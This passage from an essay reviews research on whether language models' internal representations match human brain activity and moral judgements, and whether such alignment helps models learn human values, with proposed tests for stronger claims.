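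Intervening on a model's activity gives stronger evidence that the model uses such information. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) identifies directions in a model's activity that correspond to moral foundations. Changing the activity along these directions consistently shifted the model's moral inclination. A related method made the model better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and reduced unnecessary refusals. The result ties moral representations to behaviour, but it also suggests that having moral concepts does not fix a model's inclination, since an engineer can change it.

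Emotion is a useful comparison because few people would infer from a score that a model has feelings. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), language models made millions of judgements about how similar 2,180 emotional videos were. The judgements of a model that processes video as well as text predicted viewers' brain activity significantly better than people's own ratings did. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), model ratings predicted activity in more brain regions than human ratings did for one of three short films. The effects in the other two films were more limited.

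These models do not have more human emotions than humans do. The 2025 paper has a better explanation, that a large number of similarity judgements captures finer distinctions than a rating scale does. Similarly, a model could describe the brain's response to injustice better than any questionnaire and still be indifferent to injustice.

### Why human-like representations might still help

Defenders of this research make a more careful argument than one that infers shared values from high scores. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general framework and defines representational alignment as the degree to which two systems, biological or artificial, represent the same stimuli in the same way. According to the paper, two systems can give matching outputs without such alignment, and alignment doesn't guarantee that their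 outputs will match. But a system's representations limit what it can easily learn to do, so human-like representations could make it easier to teach the system human values.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models with high or low alignment with human representations learned better from a few examples than models in between. A modest increase in alignment could therefore make learning worse.

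Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the idea directly on values. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." One group of 200 people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. They also obtained similarity scores for the actions from about 20 language models. The correlation between each model's scores and the human similarity judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest.

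A simple learning agent then used each table as its fixed representation. Over 1,000 steps, the agent chose among 25 of the actions and received the human rating of each choice as a reward. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like representations generally chose better among the new actions. Across the language models, the correlation between alignment and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, with a correlation of −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

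They also compared the human similarities with a table based only on the length of each description. The scores below are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the agent had to learn | Phase | Human similarities | Length similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Learning | 80.0 | 44.1 |
| Morality | New actions | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Description length | Learning | 70.2 | 80.4 |
| Description length | New actions | 48.3 | 44.3 |

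Human similarities helped the agent greatly with morality, and length similarities helped it learn about length, at least for the actions it had practised on. In another test, the researchers gradually blended the language models' tables with the human one, and the agents' performance improved. This test changed the representation directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation across models that alignment causes the improvement.

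None of this makes the representation itself good. Wynn and colleagues' theory gives the agent's prediction for new actions as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y_{\text{taught}}$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among the actions that the agent has learned about, $K_*$ holds their similarities to the new actions, and $y_{\text{taught}}$ holds the ratings. The prediction is linear in the ratings, so reversing every rating reverses every prediction. For example, take ratings as distances above or below the midpoint of 50. An agent learns that stealing a quarter rates 10, or −40 from the midpoint. If refusing to pay a taxi driver has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing, and a similarity of 1 means the same action, the agent predicts 0.8 × (−40) = −32, a rating of 18. A teacher with the opposite values rates the theft at 90, and the same agent then predicts 82.

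A human-like representation therefore helps an agent learn a cruel person's values as efficiently as a kind person's, since the values come from the ratings. Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient. They used similarity judgements, not brain recordings. People may judge two actions similar partly because both are wrong, so the judgements may already contain some of what the agent has to learn. It is an open question whether a match with brain activity would help as much.

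The benefit may also be small for models that companies have already trained to follow human preferences. When Wynn and colleagues gave a version of the task to nine large language models, the correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.10. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, so there was little room for improvement.

### Brain data as a training signal

If human-like representations are useful, developers could try to create them by training models on brain recordings. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues evaluate this idea and several others, including imitating the brain's architecture and using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems. They argue that people are an attractive model for AI because they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and can cooperate. The argument is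 stronger for abilities such as coping with unfamiliar situations than for values, since people who harm others also have human brains.

Some evidence suggests that training networks on brain data improves their abilities. Karpov and colleagues cite work by Dapello and others, who trained a vision network to match recordings from macaque IT. The network then behaved more like people and was more resistant to small image changes designed to cause errors. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models trained on the fMRI responses of several people. Their improved match to brain responses generalised across individuals, and they also did better on tasks that depend on meaning. Merlin and Toneva's brain-trained language models likewise improved, especially on grammar and meaning.

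All these tests measure competence. Merlin and Toneva's evaluation, for example, includes no measure of safety or values. A model that understands language better could be safer, because it would misread fewer instructions, but it would also understand harmful instructions better. Karpov and colleagues ran the one trial here that trained on recordings of moral judgement, and they found no improvement.

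Interest in the approach is nevertheless growing. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products, directly on human brain data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports a hope that more human-like internal processing will reduce shortcut learning in critical systems. A single model of brain activity already needs tens of thousands of hours of recordings, and the paper warns that treating brain data as a general resource for AI will increase the pressure to collect it outside clinics and laboratories.

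### Tests for the stronger claims

A high score on ordinary photographs or stories can justify the claim that a model carries some of the information the brain carries about them. A high score on well-controlled moral material could justify the same claim about what people find wrong. The stronger claims that a model shares human concepts or values need other evidence.

| Claim about the model | Test |
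|---|---|
| Its activity reflects what people find wrong | It predicts brain regions involved in moral judgement better than visual regions, with topic and length held constant |
| It has the human concept of harm | It classifies new cases in which harm occurs without its usual signs, and responds correctly when victim and attacker change places |
| It uses the concept to decide | Changing its harm-related activity changes its choices in the expected direction |
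| It weighs harm against other values as people do | People and the model rank the same conflicting values in similar ways |
| It reliably acts on those values | It makes the same choices across wordings and situations, even when harm would bring a reward |

Researchers already have suitable recordings for the first test. In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026) scanned people watching a film rich in moral content and had other people rate it from moment to moment on 20 moral dimensions. In *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues describe a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong people find an action. A researcher could check whether a language model predicts that pattern better than a simple description of each scene's topic.

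*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) cautions that a model may match people on concepts that have little effect on how it performs a task, which is why the second and third tests matter. For the fourth test, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from psychology in which people sort statements against one another. The sorting shows how a person or model prioritises competing values as a system, which separate questions about each value can miss.

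The last test has to rule out effects of wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a language model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold up. A model whose choice depends on how the options are labelled has not shown a stable preference between them, even if its activity predicts brain activity well.
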